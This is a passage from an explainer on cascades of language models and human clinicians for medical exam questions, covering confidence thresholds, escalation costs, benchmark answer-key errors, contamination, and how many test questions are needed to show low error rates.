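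The trained copies can also form a cascade. The most cautious copy answers first, and whenever a copy abstains, the problem passes to a less cautious one. On MATH, four copies in sequence got 88.5% of problems right and 6.9% wrong and abstained on 4.6%. Adding the copy trained without a penalty eliminated nearly all the remaining abstentions, but only about a third of the extra answers were right. In a medical cascade, the questions on which all four copies abstained would go to a clinician.

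Changing the threshold is harder with this method because each copy is trained with a fixed penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train a single model on MATH to read the penalty from the prompt and adjust to it. Its abstention rate changed by only eight percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 for the separate copies. For now, a hospital that wanted different thresholds for minor and serious questions would need to train a model for each.

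## Cascades of two models and a clinician

Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-Effective Human–AI Decision-Making*, combine confidence scores, deferral and escalation in a system of two models and a human expert. An earlier workshop version tested the system on MedQA, MedMCQA and two sets of school science questions, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge. The later version, from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, adds MMLU, a test of many school and professional subjects. All results here come from the workshop version, which used open models from the Llama and Qwen families with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

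### From the base model to the expert

The system handles a question in these steps:

1. The small model, called the base model, reasons through the question and chooses an option.
2. A model checks the answer by replying YES or NO, and the probabilities of the two replies give a raw score. Either the base model or the large one can do the checking.
3. A formula fitted to 100 questions with known answers converts the raw score into a confidence score and a spread, which measures how uncertain the confidence score itself is.
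4. If the confidence score is above the deferral threshold and the spread is below an uncertainty threshold, the system returns the base model's answer.
5. If the confidence score is at or below the deferral threshold, the large model answers the question afresh, and the system repeats steps 2 and 3 for the new answer.
6. If the new spread is below the large model's own uncertainty threshold, the system returns the large model's answer. Otherwise it escalates the question.
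7. The expert's answer joins the labelled data, and the system adjusts its three thresholds.

The spread comes from a Bayesian version of logistic regression, which considers many curves instead of only the best one and weights each by how well it fits the labelled answers. The spread is the standard deviation of the probabilities these weighted curves give for a raw score. For example, if about two thirds of the weight is on curves that turn a raw score of 0.85 into a probability between 0.71 and 0.77, the confidence score is 0.74 and the spread is 0.03.

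The two versions differ on how to handle a question when the base model's answer has both low confidence and a wide spread. The main formula on Fanconi and van der Schaar's NeurIPS poster sends the question to the large model, while the workshop version's formulas escalate it directly to the clinician.

The large model checks every answer from the base model, which is cheaper than answering every question itself. In the experiments, writing a token cost five times as much as reading one. Suppose a question takes up 200 tokens and the base model's reasoning another 300. To check the answer, the large model reads 500 tokens and writes one, which costs 505 units. To answer the question itself with equally long reasoning, it would read 200 tokens and write 300, which would cost 1,700 units. The check therefore costs about 30% as much as a new answer, so the cascade saves money only if it keeps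 more than about 30% of the base model's answers.

### System risk

The system chooses its thresholds to minimise a quantity called system risk:

> R = P(error and no abstention) + λc × E[cost] + λa × P(abstention)

The first term is the share of all questions that the system answers wrongly. E[cost] is the average computing cost per question. The two λ values convert computing costs and abstentions into an equivalent number of errors. Zellinger and colleagues minimise the same quantity in their work on abstention.

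The experiments treat the expert as always right, so λa is c/L. Fanconi and van der Schaar's workshop experiments set λa to 0.1, which implies that an error costs $500 if a consultation costs $50. By Chow's rule, the cascade should then escalate any answer with less than a 90% chance of being right. If the expert were right only 90% of the time, this value would make sense only if the consultation were free.

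In the workshop experiments, λc was 0.00001, so 10,000 units of computing cost counted as much as one escalation. Suppose a cascade uses 1,000 units per question, answers 700 questions in every 1,000 with 70 errors, and escalates the other 300. Its risk is 0.07 for errors, 0.01 for computing and 0.03 for escalations, or 0.11 in total. If it also returned its answers to those 300 questions and got half of them wrong, the risk would be 0.22 + 0.01 = 0.23, about twice as high.

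However, the workshop version's formula for adjusting the thresholds does not match this definition. It replaces the first term with 1 − P(correct), where only answers that the system returns can be correct. Every abstention then counts as an error and also incurs the 0.1 penalty, so an escalation counts as 1.1 errors, more than an answer that is certain to be wrong. In the same example, escalating the 300 questions would give a risk of 0.37 + 0.01 + 0.03 = 0.41, which is higher than if the system returned its guesses. If the software follows the printed formula, adjusting the thresholds would steadily reduce the number of escalations.

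### Results on science and medical questions

The main test of the cascade covers only the two models. It measures how much accuracy the cascade adds per extra unit of computing, compared with replacing the base model with the large one. Suppose the base model is right 40% of the time using 1 unit per question, and the large model is right 60% of the time using 11. Switching to the large model adds 2 percentage points per extra unit. A cascade that is right 55% of the time using 6 units adds 3 points per extra unit, a gain of 50%. A gain of zero means the cascade does no better than sending questions to the large model at random.

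The table gives this gain in cost-efficiency, with its standard error, for the four pairs of models. In each pair, the large model checked the base model's answer once, with a YES or NO, and the system calibrated the score.

| Cascade | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | MedQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B to 8B | 118% ± 16 | 38% ± 14 | 5.6% ± 9.7 | −3.7% ± 9.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B to 7B | 243% ± 36 | 89% ± 26 | 1.7% ± 16.3 | −10.0% ± 10.1 |
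| Llama 3B to 8B | 77% ± 112 | −1% ± 84 | −34.4% ± 46.2 | −38.6% ± 20.3 |
| Qwen 3B to 7B | 314% ± 136 | 99% ± 76 | −23.7% ± 17.4 | −17.1% ± 16.5 |

On the easy science questions, the Llama 1B to 8B cascade gained more than twice as much accuracy per unit of cost as the large model did. On medical questions, none of the eight results is clearly above zero, and six are below it. The small gain of 5.6% on MedQA is in doubt because the appendix of the workshop version lists −6.6% for the same test. With a standard error of nearly 10 points, either figure is consistent with no gain.

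An uninformative check leads to negative results, because it uses compute and the cascade still chooses which questions to defer no better than at random. An 8-billion-parameter model can probably recognise a wrong answer about school science much more often than one about drug treatment. Results were generally even worse when the base model checked its own answers, with the Qwen 3B to 7B cascade losing 52% (± 16) on MedQA. Repeating the check five times used more compute and did not reliably help on medical questions.

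The cascade may work somewhat better on MedMCQA than the table suggests. With raw scores instead of calibrated ones, the gain was 30% (± 12) for Llama 1B to 8B and 35% (± 14) for Qwen 1.5B to 7B. Recalibration normally keeps the scores in the same order, so a threshold could select the same questions with either kind of score. But this test deferred each question at random, with a probability that depended on its score. If calibration squeezes weak scores into a narrow band, say 0.35 to 0.55, every question has a similar chance of deferral and most of the information in the scores is unused. A fixed threshold might have preserved the gain. On MedQA, the raw scores gave no clear gain either, at 7% (± 10) and 22% (± 19).

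A second experiment added the human expert and let the thresholds adjust over 1,000 questions from each set. It compared the Llama 1B to 8B cascade with each model used singly, with the same expert available for escalation in every case. The measure was "cumulative regret", here the running total of system risk. The cascade had a lower total than either single model on both science sets and on MedMCQA. The result on MedQA was unclear, which the workshop version attributes to poor confidence estimates.

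The result on MedMCQA is the best evidence that the three-tier system works on medical questions, but it is weak. As printed, the risk formula takes the share of right answers from the system's own confidence scores instead of the answer key, so an overconfident system would look better than it was. A lower total also doesn't show how many questions went to the expert.

Descriptions of the later version are more positive. The van der Schaar Lab (2025), which developed the system, announced that it had improved both accuracy and efficiency across general and medical question sets. The NeurIPS abstract limits the claim to "most cases". For medical questions, the workshop figures don't support either claim about efficiency, at least for models of this size.

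### Escalating on the spread

In the thyroid example at the start, the cascade escalated because the large model's confidence score of 0.74 was too low. Fanconi and van der Schaar's rule, whose thresholds start at 0.5 for confidence and 0.05 for both spreads, would treat the question differently. The small model's score of 0.48 is below 0.5, so the large model answers. If the large model's score of 0.74 has a spread of 0.03, the system returns its answer, even though the answer has a 26% chance of being wrong and an escalation is penalized only a tenth as much as an error.

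The rule sets no minimum for the large model's confidence, so it would also return an answer with a confidence score of 0.30 and a spread of 0.03. Fanconi and van der Schaar's poster describes the system as seeking human input "when confidence remains low", but the formula beside this text tests only the spread.

The confidence score estimates how likely the answer is to be right, while the spread reflects how much labelled data the system has about answers with similar scores. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and its raw scores are unrelated to whether its answers are right. After 100 labelled questions, the system would give every answer a confidence score of about 0.60 with a spread of roughly 0.049 (the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100). This is just under the starting threshold, so the system would return every answer, and 40% would be wrong. After 400 labelled questions, the spread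 would fall to about 0.024, making escalation even less likely although the model would be no more accurate.

A wide spread is still a good reason for caution. When a raw score is unlike any in the labelled data, the system has little basis for its estimate, and an expert's answer would improve its later estimates more than usual. A better rule would be to escalate if the spread is too wide or the large model's confidence is below 0.9, the threshold that Chow's rule gives when λa is 0.1.

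### Learning thresholds from escalated questions

The system adjusts its thresholds by gradient descent. It calculates how a slight change in each threshold would affect the risk, then moves each one in the direction that lowers the risk. During training, it uses gradual rules instead of strict yes-or-no ones, because a tiny change to a strict threshold usually changes no decision and so leaves the risk the same. If the deferral threshold is 0.50 and a question scores 0.48, for example, the calculation might count the question as 73% deferred and 27% answered. Raising the threshold slightly changes those percentages, so the system can calculate whether the change would lower the risk.

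In the experiments, the system collected expert answers in batches of ten and used them to update the thresholds. It added only escalated questions to its labelled data, so, like Saketos and colleagues' method, it learns nothing from the questions it answers without a clinician. If the uncertainty thresholds rise so far that it stops escalating, it can no longer correct them. The formula that counts an escalation as 1.1 errors would push them upward. One safeguard would be to send a random 1% or 2% of the confident answers to a clinician. At $50 a consultation, this would cost $500 to $1,000 for every 1,000 confident answers.

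The system also treats every label as correct. This was true in the experiments because the answer key stood in for the expert. But suppose the model and the clinician are each right 90% of the time on a group of four-option questions, and their mistakes are unrelated. They would agree on only about 81% of the questions, so the system would underestimate the model's accuracy by about nine percentage points and escalate too often. If they tend to make the same mistakes, the system would count some shared errors as right answers and raise its confidence in cases where neither answer is reliable.

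According to the workshop version, sparse or noisy feedback could hinder the system, and the starting thresholds affect the final ones. Some settings for computing cost and abstention also lead to trivial solutions, in which the system uses only one of its models.

### Early abstention

Zellinger and colleagues base abstention on low confidence instead of a wide spread, and their small model can abstain before the large model runs. Early abstention makes sense because small and large models often get the same questions wrong, so a very low confidence score from the small model suggests that the large model would also have abstained.

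Zellinger and colleagues set the last model of a cascade to abstain on the 20% or 30% of questions where it was least confident, then tested whether the earlier models' confidence scores could predict those abstentions. One cascade had five Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, another had two GPT-4o models, and a third had two Qwen models. The predictions were better than chance. The earlier models could often identify a small share of the abstentions with few false alarms, but not most of them.

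Their worked example shows what such a prediction saves. The large model would abstain on 30% of all questions:

1. The small model anticipates a fifth of these abstentions, or 6% of all questions.
2. It is right in 80% of the cases where it abstains, so it also abstains on another 1.5% of questions that the large model would have answered.
3. Together, 7.5% of questions skip the large model, and each of them costs about a tenth as much as it otherwise would.
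4. If the original computing cost is C, the new cost is 0.925C + 0.075 × C/10 = 0.9325C, a saving of 6.75%. The abstention rate rises from 30% to 31.5%.

Zellinger and colleagues then compared early abstention with abstention by the last model only, using 16 pairs of models on six sets of questions. For each pair, they chose the best thresholds for a range of values of λc and λa and averaged the results.

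| Change with early abstention | Average of six sets | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | −5.0% (from 13.7% to 13.0%) | −1.6% (from 19.7% to 19.4%) |
| Computing cost | −13.0% | −11.1% |
| Abstention rate | +4.1 percentage points | +2.2 percentage points |
| Overall loss (system risk) | −2.2% | −1.9% |

The error rate fell because the models answered fewer questions, and the ones they dropped were harder than average. On MedMCQA, the change in overall loss ranged from a 5.7% decrease to a 1.1% increase, depending on the pair of models. The largest improvements came from cascades ending in the 405-billion-parameter Llama model, where each avoided call saved the most.

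In a medical cascade, early abstention saves much less on computing than it adds in consultation costs. On 1,000 MedMCQA questions, it sends 22 more to a clinician, at a cost of $1,100. Even if the cascade's computing costs $0.10 a question, an 11% saving is worth only $11. With a perfect clinician, early abstention also results in about three fewer wrong answers, so it is worth the expense only if an error costs more than about $360. A clinician who is right 90% of the time would get about two of the 22 questions wrong, leaving one fewer error overall and raising the break-even cost of an error to roughly $1,100.

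These calculations use averages over many values of λa, including some at which the penalty for abstaining is very low. A designer who entered the true cost of a consultation would get lower abstention thresholds and fewer extra escalations, but also a smaller saving. Zellinger and colleagues found that the benefits were concentrated where computing costs mattered and the penalty for abstaining was low to moderate. A free study aid that can decline to answer a student fits these conditions much better than a clinic does.

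### The German "rescue" study

Correlated errors also limit how many mistakes a second model can correct. Kirchberger (2026), in *A 2-Tiered Rescue Protocol to Mitigate Difficulty-Based Failures of ChatGPT (GPT-5)*, measured this limit on all 316 questions of a German medical licensing exam from autumn 2024, including those with images. A quick model answered every question, and a slower model from the same company then tried the ones the quick model got wrong.

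| | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Quick model | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 Instant |
| Right answers, quick model | 289 (91.5%) | 289 (91.5%) |
| Slower model | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Thinking |
| Errors corrected | 9 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Right answers after correction | 298 (94.3%) | 302 (95.6%) |

The slower model received each question in a new session, with no hint that an earlier answer had been wrong. A model that is right 95% of the time would have corrected about 26 of the 27 errors if its mistakes were unrelated to the quick model's. GPT-5 Thinking corrected 13. The remaining errors were probably on questions that are hard for both models, which students also find hard. Both quick models correctly answered about 99% of the questions that students found easiest, but only about 80% of the hardest. Accuracy still fell with difficulty after the corrections.

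This procedure could not be used in practice because it called the slower model when the first model's answer did not match the answer key, and a system that had the answer key would not need a second model. The final accuracies are also higher than a real cascade of these models would reach on the same questions. A confidence score would miss some errors and would send some correct answers to the slower model, which could replace them with wrong ones.

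Suppose a confidence score picked out 60 questions, including 20 of GPT-5 Instant's 27 errors. GPT-5 Thinking would correct about ten of the 20. If it also changed one of the 40 right answers to a wrong one, the final score would be 298 out of 316, or 94.3%, instead of 95.6%. Eighteen wrong answers would remain, and the system would need another confidence score to decide which questions to send to a clinician.

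In Kirchberger's data, disagreement between the two quick models could trigger escalation without an answer key. Both models were right on 278 questions, exactly one was right on 22, and both were wrong on 16. A cascade that escalated every disagreement would send the clinician the 22 questions and any of the 16 on which the models chose different wrong options, which is between 7% and 12% of the exam. If the clinician were always right, at least 300 of the 316 final answers would be right (94.9%). If the clinician were right 90% of the time, the minimum would be about 94.2%. Either result is close to what the rescue achieved with the answer key, although up to 16 shared errors would still not reach the clinician.

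Response time is another possible trigger, but only for GPT-5 Instant, which took a median of two seconds on questions it got wrong and one second on those it got right. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no such difference. Response times also depend on how busy the provider's servers are, so a designer would have to test this signal under working conditions.

### Quick and extended reasoning

The second tier can be a slower mode rather than a larger model. In the slower mode, a model writes out more reasoning before it answers. The OpenAI half of the German study compares two such modes. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (Burleigh, 2026) describes an essay-marking system in which a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters first gives a quick score. If confidence is low, the same model scores the essay in a slower mode and also writes an explanation.

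Extended reasoning can help when the model has the necessary facts and failed to combine them. It is less likely to help when a fact is missing, because more reasoning cannot supply it. The German results allow a rough comparison between reasoning for longer and asking a different model:

| | Slower model, same company | Quick model, other company |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant's 27 errors | 13 right | 11 right |
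| Gemini 2.5 Flash's 27 errors | 9 right | 11 right |

A quick model from another company correctly answered about as many of the questions the original model got wrong as a slower model from the original model's company did, but these numbers are too small to rank the two approaches. The other company's quick model is useful for identifying doubtful questions, but using it for every answer would not have raised accuracy, because it also got 11 questions wrong that the original model had got right.

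*CascadeDebate*, by Chang, Kwon and colleagues, uses the extra computing just before a question moves up a cascade that also ends with human experts. When a tier is uncertain, several copies of a model discuss the question, which moves to a more expensive model or a person only if they fail to reach a consensus. This addresses a weakness of cascades with a single model at each tier, which can escalate questions too early when the model is underconfident. But in a medical cascade, models that lack the same fact could agree on a wrong answer, and the question would then not reach a clinician who knew the right one.

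### Newer small models

Fanconi and van der Schaar's weak medical results come from models that were small even by 2025 standards. More recent small models can do much better as the first tier, at least outside medicine. Burleigh tested three pairs of small and large models from 2025 and 2026 on 2,100 decisions about whether students had explained a maths problem correctly. Only the large models used extended reasoning. The small models stated their confidence as a number from 0 to 100. A majority vote of three human experts determined the correct answers.

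| Small model | Large model | Accuracy, small | Accuracy, large | AUROC of small model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.7% | 92.9% | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5.4 | 88.2% | 91.0% | 0.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.5% | 92.5% | 0.68 |

The Claude cascade agreed with the experts almost as much as Claude Opus did (0.80 against 0.82 on a scale that corrects for chance), at 76% lower cost and with 61% less waiting. The GPT cascade also showed no detectable loss of agreement compared with its large model. The Gemini cascade could not match its large model at any threshold, because the small model gave only three different confidence values across all 2,100 decisions, and its confidence was nearly always close to 100.

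The Gemini cascade failed even though its small model was more accurate than GPT-5.4-nano. As in Zellinger and Thomson's experiment with Llama 3.1 405B, the first model's ability to detect its own mistakes mattered more than its accuracy. Burleigh names two further conditions for a worthwhile cascade: the large model must be clearly better on the questions it receives, and the small one must answer enough questions itself to cover the cost of running both. The Claude pair easily met the second condition, but its large model could add little accuracy.

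Claude Haiku's average confidence was also lower when the human experts disagreed. It was 0.83 on the 10% of decisions that split the experts, compared with 0.91 where they were unanimous. If medical questions follow the same pattern, a cascade that works as intended will send clinicians a disproportionate share of the questions on which clinicians disagree. The clinician's accuracy on escalated questions, h, would then be lower than their accuracy on the whole exam, and a threshold based on whole-exam accuracy would escalate too often.

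## What tests on exam questions show

Researchers can use exam questions to test the model's part of a cascade without recruiting clinicians. With the answer key and the model's answers and confidence scores, they can work out what the cascade would have returned at any threshold. The results across thresholds form a risk-coverage curve, which describes the answers the model returns but not what happens to the questions sent to experts.

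### Reading a risk-coverage curve

Software draws the curve by sorting the answers from most to least confident and working down the list. After each answer, it records the coverage and the error rate up to that point. Suppose a model answers ten questions and its three errors are fourth, eighth and tenth on the list.

| Answers returned | Coverage | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 0 | 0% |
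| 4 | 40% | 1 | 25% |
| 7 | 70% | 1 | 14% |
| 8 | 80% | 2 | 25% |
| 10 | 100% | 3 | 30% |

The last row shows the model's error rate without a threshold. The error rate can also fall as coverage rises. Here, returning seven answers instead of four lowers it because the three extra answers are right.

The area under the curve is the average error rate over all levels of coverage, so a smaller area is better. In this example it is 0.15. It would be 0.06 if the three errors were at the bottom of the list, and about 0.30 if the scores were unrelated to the errors.

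The area under the risk-coverage curve gives equal weight to every level of coverage, including levels a clinic would never use. Suppose model A gets 5% of questions wrong and its confidence scores are unrelated to its errors, so its area is 0.05. Model B gets 20% wrong, but its errors all have the lowest scores, so its area is about 0.02. If clinicians can take the lowest-scoring fifth of the questions, B is the better choice because none of its remaining answers are wrong. If they can take only 2%, about 18% of B's remaining answers are wrong, compared with 5% of A's.

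Accuracy at a fixed coverage avoids this problem. The designer decides what share of questions the clinicians can take and compares models on the rest. Tied scores can make this difficult, however. If a model answers each question 20 times, all 20 answers may match on hundreds of questions, and no threshold can separate those questions.

Comparing models at a fixed threshold is less informative. Freyer, Glauert and colleagues tested 13 "decision models", which return a choice and a probability for each option instead of writing text (*Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, 2026). Among MedQA answers with a probability of at least 0.90, the error rate ranged from 1.7% to 12.8% across models. If the probabilities were calibrated, the error rate would be at most 10%.

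### The Med-PaLM experiment

*Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, the 2023 paper that introduced Google's medical model Med-PaLM, included an early test of selective prediction on medical questions. A related model, the 540-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM, reasoned through each MedQA question 41 times, and the number of matching answers served as the confidence score. When the system withheld its answers to the 45% of questions with the least agreement, accuracy on the rest reached 82.5%.

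The paper reports an accuracy of 67.6% at full coverage. That figure comes from 11 attempts per question instead of 41, so it only approximates the end point of the same curve.

The 82.5% is not the accuracy of a cascade, because it leaves out nearly half the questions. The accuracy of the whole system is

> coverage × accuracy on returned answers + (1 − coverage) × clinician's accuracy on the other questions

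| Clinician's accuracy on withheld questions | Calculation | Accuracy of the whole system |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.55 × 82.5% + 0.45 × 100% | 90.4% |
| 87% | 0.55 × 82.5% + 0.45 × 87% | 84.5% |
| 75% | 0.55 × 82.5% + 0.45 × 75% | 79.1% |

The system returns wrong answers to about 120 of the 1,273 test questions, so even a perfect clinician cannot raise total accuracy above 90.4%. If 67.6% is close to the model's true accuracy at full coverage, the model would have answered about 49% of the withheld questions correctly, and any clinician who scores higher than that on those questions would raise total accuracy.

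A clinician who answers 87% of all the questions correctly would still be more accurate alone than the cascade, which gets 84.5% right. For every 100 questions, the cascade makes about 2.5 more errors but saves 55 consultations. At $50 a consultation, that saving is worth the extra errors only if each error costs less than about $1,100.

#### Why withheld questions may be harder for clinicians

The whole system reaches 84.5% accuracy only if a clinician does as well on the withheld questions as on the whole exam, which is unlikely if people and models find the same questions hard. Suppose a clinician scores 87% overall and 95% on the questions the model keeps. They must then score about 77% on the withheld questions, which lowers the system's accuracy to 80.1%.

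Some evidence suggests that difficulty overlaps in this way. In the German exam study, the models did worst on the questions that students found hardest. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) included a set of MedQA questions on which a GPT-4 model scored only 20%. Clinicians evaluated the model's answers without seeing the answer key. One of the two groups of clinicians reached conclusions that matched the key on 45.6% of the first 149 questions. After the researchers warned them that the model did badly on this set, their conclusions matched the key on 57.6% of the last 170.

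These results measure clinicians' accuracy imperfectly. The model's arguments may have misled some clinicians, and some had trained in the UK, where practice differs from the American standards behind the questions. The paper also acknowledges that the answer key may have been wrong.

### Where the "human expert" scores come from

Papers on medical question answering often give human expert scores of 87% on MedQA and 90% on MedMCQA. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) compares recent models with both figures. *AgentClinic* (2024) repeats the 87% and cites *Can large language models reason about medical questions?* (Liévin, Hother and colleagues, 2022). That paper lists both figures, taken from earlier work, beside its models' results.

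The 87% expert score seems to come from a paper about a different test, MMLU. Liévin and colleagues give the same score for MedQA and for the medical licensing questions in MMLU. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), which introduced MMLU, gives the accuracy of US medical licensing exam takers at the 95th percentile as "around 87%", without citing a source.

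If that is the origin, the 87% is the score of candidates who outscored 95% of the others on an exam they had prepared for. It doesn't come from practising doctors or from people taking the MedQA test set. The candidates may also have had more answer options per question, because MedQA omits one.

The 90% is the average mark that Pal and colleagues give for top candidates in the Indian entrance exams. The average is high because these candidates were selected for their high marks, which came from the exams themselves, not from a test on the MedMCQA questions.

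*MedXpertQA* (2025) has a better-documented baseline for its harder questions. It uses the recorded answers of senior medical students and trainees preparing for licensing exams, who got 42.6% of the text questions right. They answered the questions before the researchers rewrote them and their options. The result still describes trainees, but they attempted nearly the same questions as the models.

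So neither 87% nor 90% is a sound estimate of h, the clinician's accuracy in a cascade. A specialist might score well below 87% on an exam that covers all of medicine, or score above it if given time to look things up.

### Scores close to the ceiling

Nananukul and Kejriwal tested 14 models on MedQA and MedMCQA in September 2026. Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna tied for the best score on both sets. In October, Freyer and colleagues obtained a higher MedQA score with the best of 15 configurations of text-generating models.

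| | MedQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|
| Usual "human expert" figure | 87% | 90% |
| Flan-PaLM (2023 paper) | 67.6% | 57.6% |
| Best in Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) | 94.7% | 83.8% |
| Best in Freyer and colleagues (2026) | 96.9% | not tested |

The 83.8% comes from a sample of 1,000 development questions, because the answers to the MedMCQA test set are not public. The test questions have a larger vocabulary, which Pal and colleagues take as a sign of greater complexity, so the models might score lower on them.

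A model that scores 96.9% on MedQA gets 40 of 1,273 questions wrong. A good confidence score should flag those errors, but 40 are too few to compare confidence scores precisely. If one flags 30 of them and another flags 24, the first looks much better, although the difference is only six questions.

The benefit of escalation also comes to depend almost entirely on the clinician. Suppose the cascade escalates the model's 127 least confident answers, a tenth of the total, and these include 30 of its 40 errors. The model was already right on the other 97, or 76% of the escalated answers.

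| Who answers the 127 questions | Right answers in total | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 1,233 | 96.9% |
| A clinician who is always right | 1,263 | 99.2% |
| A clinician who is right on 87% | 1,246 | 97.9% |
| A clinician who is right on 75% | 1,231 | 96.7% |

Escalation eliminates three quarters of the errors when the answer key stands in for the clinician, but slightly increases them when the clinician gets 75% of the escalated questions right. However good the confidence score is, a test without real clinicians can't show whether escalation would reduce or increase errors in practice.

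Deferral between models is just as hard to test on MedQA. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's results, DeepSeek V4 Flash got 1,196 questions right, and Qwen 3.7 Plus, which was about seven times as expensive, got 1,205. Sending every question to the more expensive model gains only nine right answers. On 52% of the MedQA questions, all 12 models in their main comparison were correct. These questions can reveal unnecessary escalations but not whether a cascade catches errors.

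### Errors in the answer key

When models make so few errors, mistakes in the test become important. For *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024), which introduced Google's Med-Gemini models, at least three US physicians answered each MedQA test question and judged the official answer. The researchers then repeatedly sampled committees of three from the physicians' votes and counted a question as flawed when all three members agreed that it was.

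On average, the committees found missing information in 3.8% of questions (about 48), probable errors in the answer key in 2.9% (about 37), and more than one defensible answer in 0.7% (about 9). Requiring only a majority vote instead of a unanimous one excluded far more questions, up to 20.9%, so the estimate depends heavily on how much agreement the researchers required.

If the answer key is wrong on 37 questions, a model that answered everything correctly would score about 97.1%. The best score that Freyer and colleagues found is three questions lower. The model with that score may have matched the wrong key on some of the flawed questions, but there is little room left for real improvement.

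Some exam questions are obviously flawed. A physician who reviewed samples for Warner and colleagues found a MedQA question about a missing electrocardiogram and a MedMCQA question whose four options were only the letters A, B, C and D. Freyer and colleagues flagged 108 MedQA questions for possibly missing images but did not check whether each image was necessary.

#### How a wrong key penalises a right answer

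Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers with very high confidence and only three are wrong. If the answer key is wrong on another 29, the test records 32 errors, for an apparent error rate of 3.2% instead of 0.3%. Suppose also that an error costs $10,000 and that a $50 consultation with a clinician always gives the right answer. The model's true expected loss is $30 per answer, less than the price of a consultation, so the model should answer. But the measured loss is $320 per answer, so a designer who trusts the key would escalate all 1,000 questions, spending $50,000 to prevent $30,000 worth of errors.

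Recalibrating the model on the same questions would build errors in the answer key into its confidence scores. Using the key in place of a clinician's answers adds another distortion. When the model is right and the key is wrong, escalating the question replaces a right answer with a wrong one, but the test counts this as an improvement. A real clinician who agreed with the model would be marked wrong.

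Flawed questions are also more likely to reach the clinician, because Med-Gemini's answers varied more on them. These questions accounted for a disproportionate share of its mistakes. In a hospital, a clinician could ask for a missing electrocardiogram, but in an exam they can only guess.

Agreement among models can help find faulty answer keys. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's study, all 12 models missed 107 of the 3,076 questions across four medical question sets. On 94 of these, at least eight models chose the same answer. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, classified the answer key as wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of the 107. But models can share a mistake, and no clinician settled these cases. A cascade that escalates only when models disagree would return many of these answers without expert review, whether the models or the key were right.

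### Questions the models may have seen

MedQA and MedMCQA have been public for years, so their questions and answers may be in a model's training data. Memorized answers could raise both accuracy and confidence, which would make a cascade perform better on these questions than on new ones.

Nananukul and Kejriwal looked for signs of this by showing models only the answer options and asking them to reconstruct the question. Another model judged whether each reconstruction matched the original. Qwen 3.7 Plus succeeded on 26.8% of questions and the weakest model on 9.3%. On average, the models correctly answered 88.4% of the questions they could reconstruct and 81.0% of the others.

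This is weak evidence of memorisation. Four distinctive options can give away the subject of a question, and questions that are easy to reconstruct may also be easy to answer. Most of the models' right answers were to questions they could not reconstruct. The earlier Med-PaLM paper also found little overlap between its multiple-choice questions and the training text.

In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, accuracy was equivalent on published questions and on new ones that experts wrote for the study. The models also made identical errors on the hardest questions, which suggests that a second model would not have corrected them. The study covers only one specialty, and accuracy was near the maximum on both kinds of question.

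Leakage could inflate scores only modestly, but even a small effect matters at high accuracy. If memorization explained the whole 7.4-point gap in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study and affected a quarter of the questions, it would add about two points to a model's score. A model that scores 97% would then have an error rate of about 5% on new questions instead of 3%.

### Changing or removing the options

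Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether models depend on seeing a familiar right answer. They took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the right option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct for 68 of them, and six models answered the original and modified versions of those 68.

Every model did worse on the altered questions, by 8.8 to 38.2 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1 had the smallest drop, from 63 right answers to 57, and Llama 3.3 70B the largest, from 55 to 29. Bedi and colleagues interpret the drops as a sign that the models rely on patterns instead of reasoning.

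That may be part of the explanation, but the altered questions are also harder, because recognising one right answer takes less knowledge than ruling out three wrong ones. The study did not test whether people's scores fall too. It also measured the models' accuracy but not their confidence. A cascade could escalate the altered questions to experts and avoid most of the harm if a model's confidence fell along with its accuracy, but it would return the wrong answers if confidence stayed high.

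In Nananukul and Kejriwal's study, removing the answer options altogether lowered average accuracy from 82.3% to 50.9% on MedQA, MedMCQA and a third set of exam-style questions. The two models with extra medical training, MedGemma 4B and 27B, had the largest drops, at 40.0 and 37.6 percentage points.

Some of this drop comes from questions that have no single answer without their options. One MedMCQA question asks for "the true statement" about a baby tooth, and many statements about the tooth are true. But doctors seldom get four options with a guarantee that one is right, so scores with the options visible probably overstate what a model can do in a clinic.

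Removing the answer options matters especially for the first model in a cascade. The average gap between smaller and larger models from the same company widened from 10.1 points with the options to 13.4 without them. A cascade that works well on multiple-choice questions may therefore need to defer more often without the options. It would also need a different confidence score if it used the probability of the answer letter.

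### How many questions high stakes require

Even with a perfect answer key and entirely new questions, a small test cannot establish a very low error rate. If the true error rate is e, the probability of getting n answers right in a row is (1 − e)ⁿ. The highest error rate that is still compatible with a perfect run, at 95% confidence, makes this probability 5%:

> (1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05, so e ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 100 right answers and no errors, the true error rate could still be about 3%. A cascade must return about 3,000 answers without an error to show that its error rate is below 1 in 1,000, or about 4,700 answers if one is wrong.

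If an error cost $50,000, a consultation cost $50 and the clinician were always right, a cascade should return the model's answer only when it has at least a 99.9% chance of being correct. MedQA's test set is too small to demonstrate this level of reliability. A perfect score on all 1,273 questions would show only that the error rate is below about 1 in 425. If the cascade returned the model's answers to 55% of the questions, as in the Med-PaLM experiment, a perfect score on those 700 answers would show only that the error rate is below about 1 in 230.

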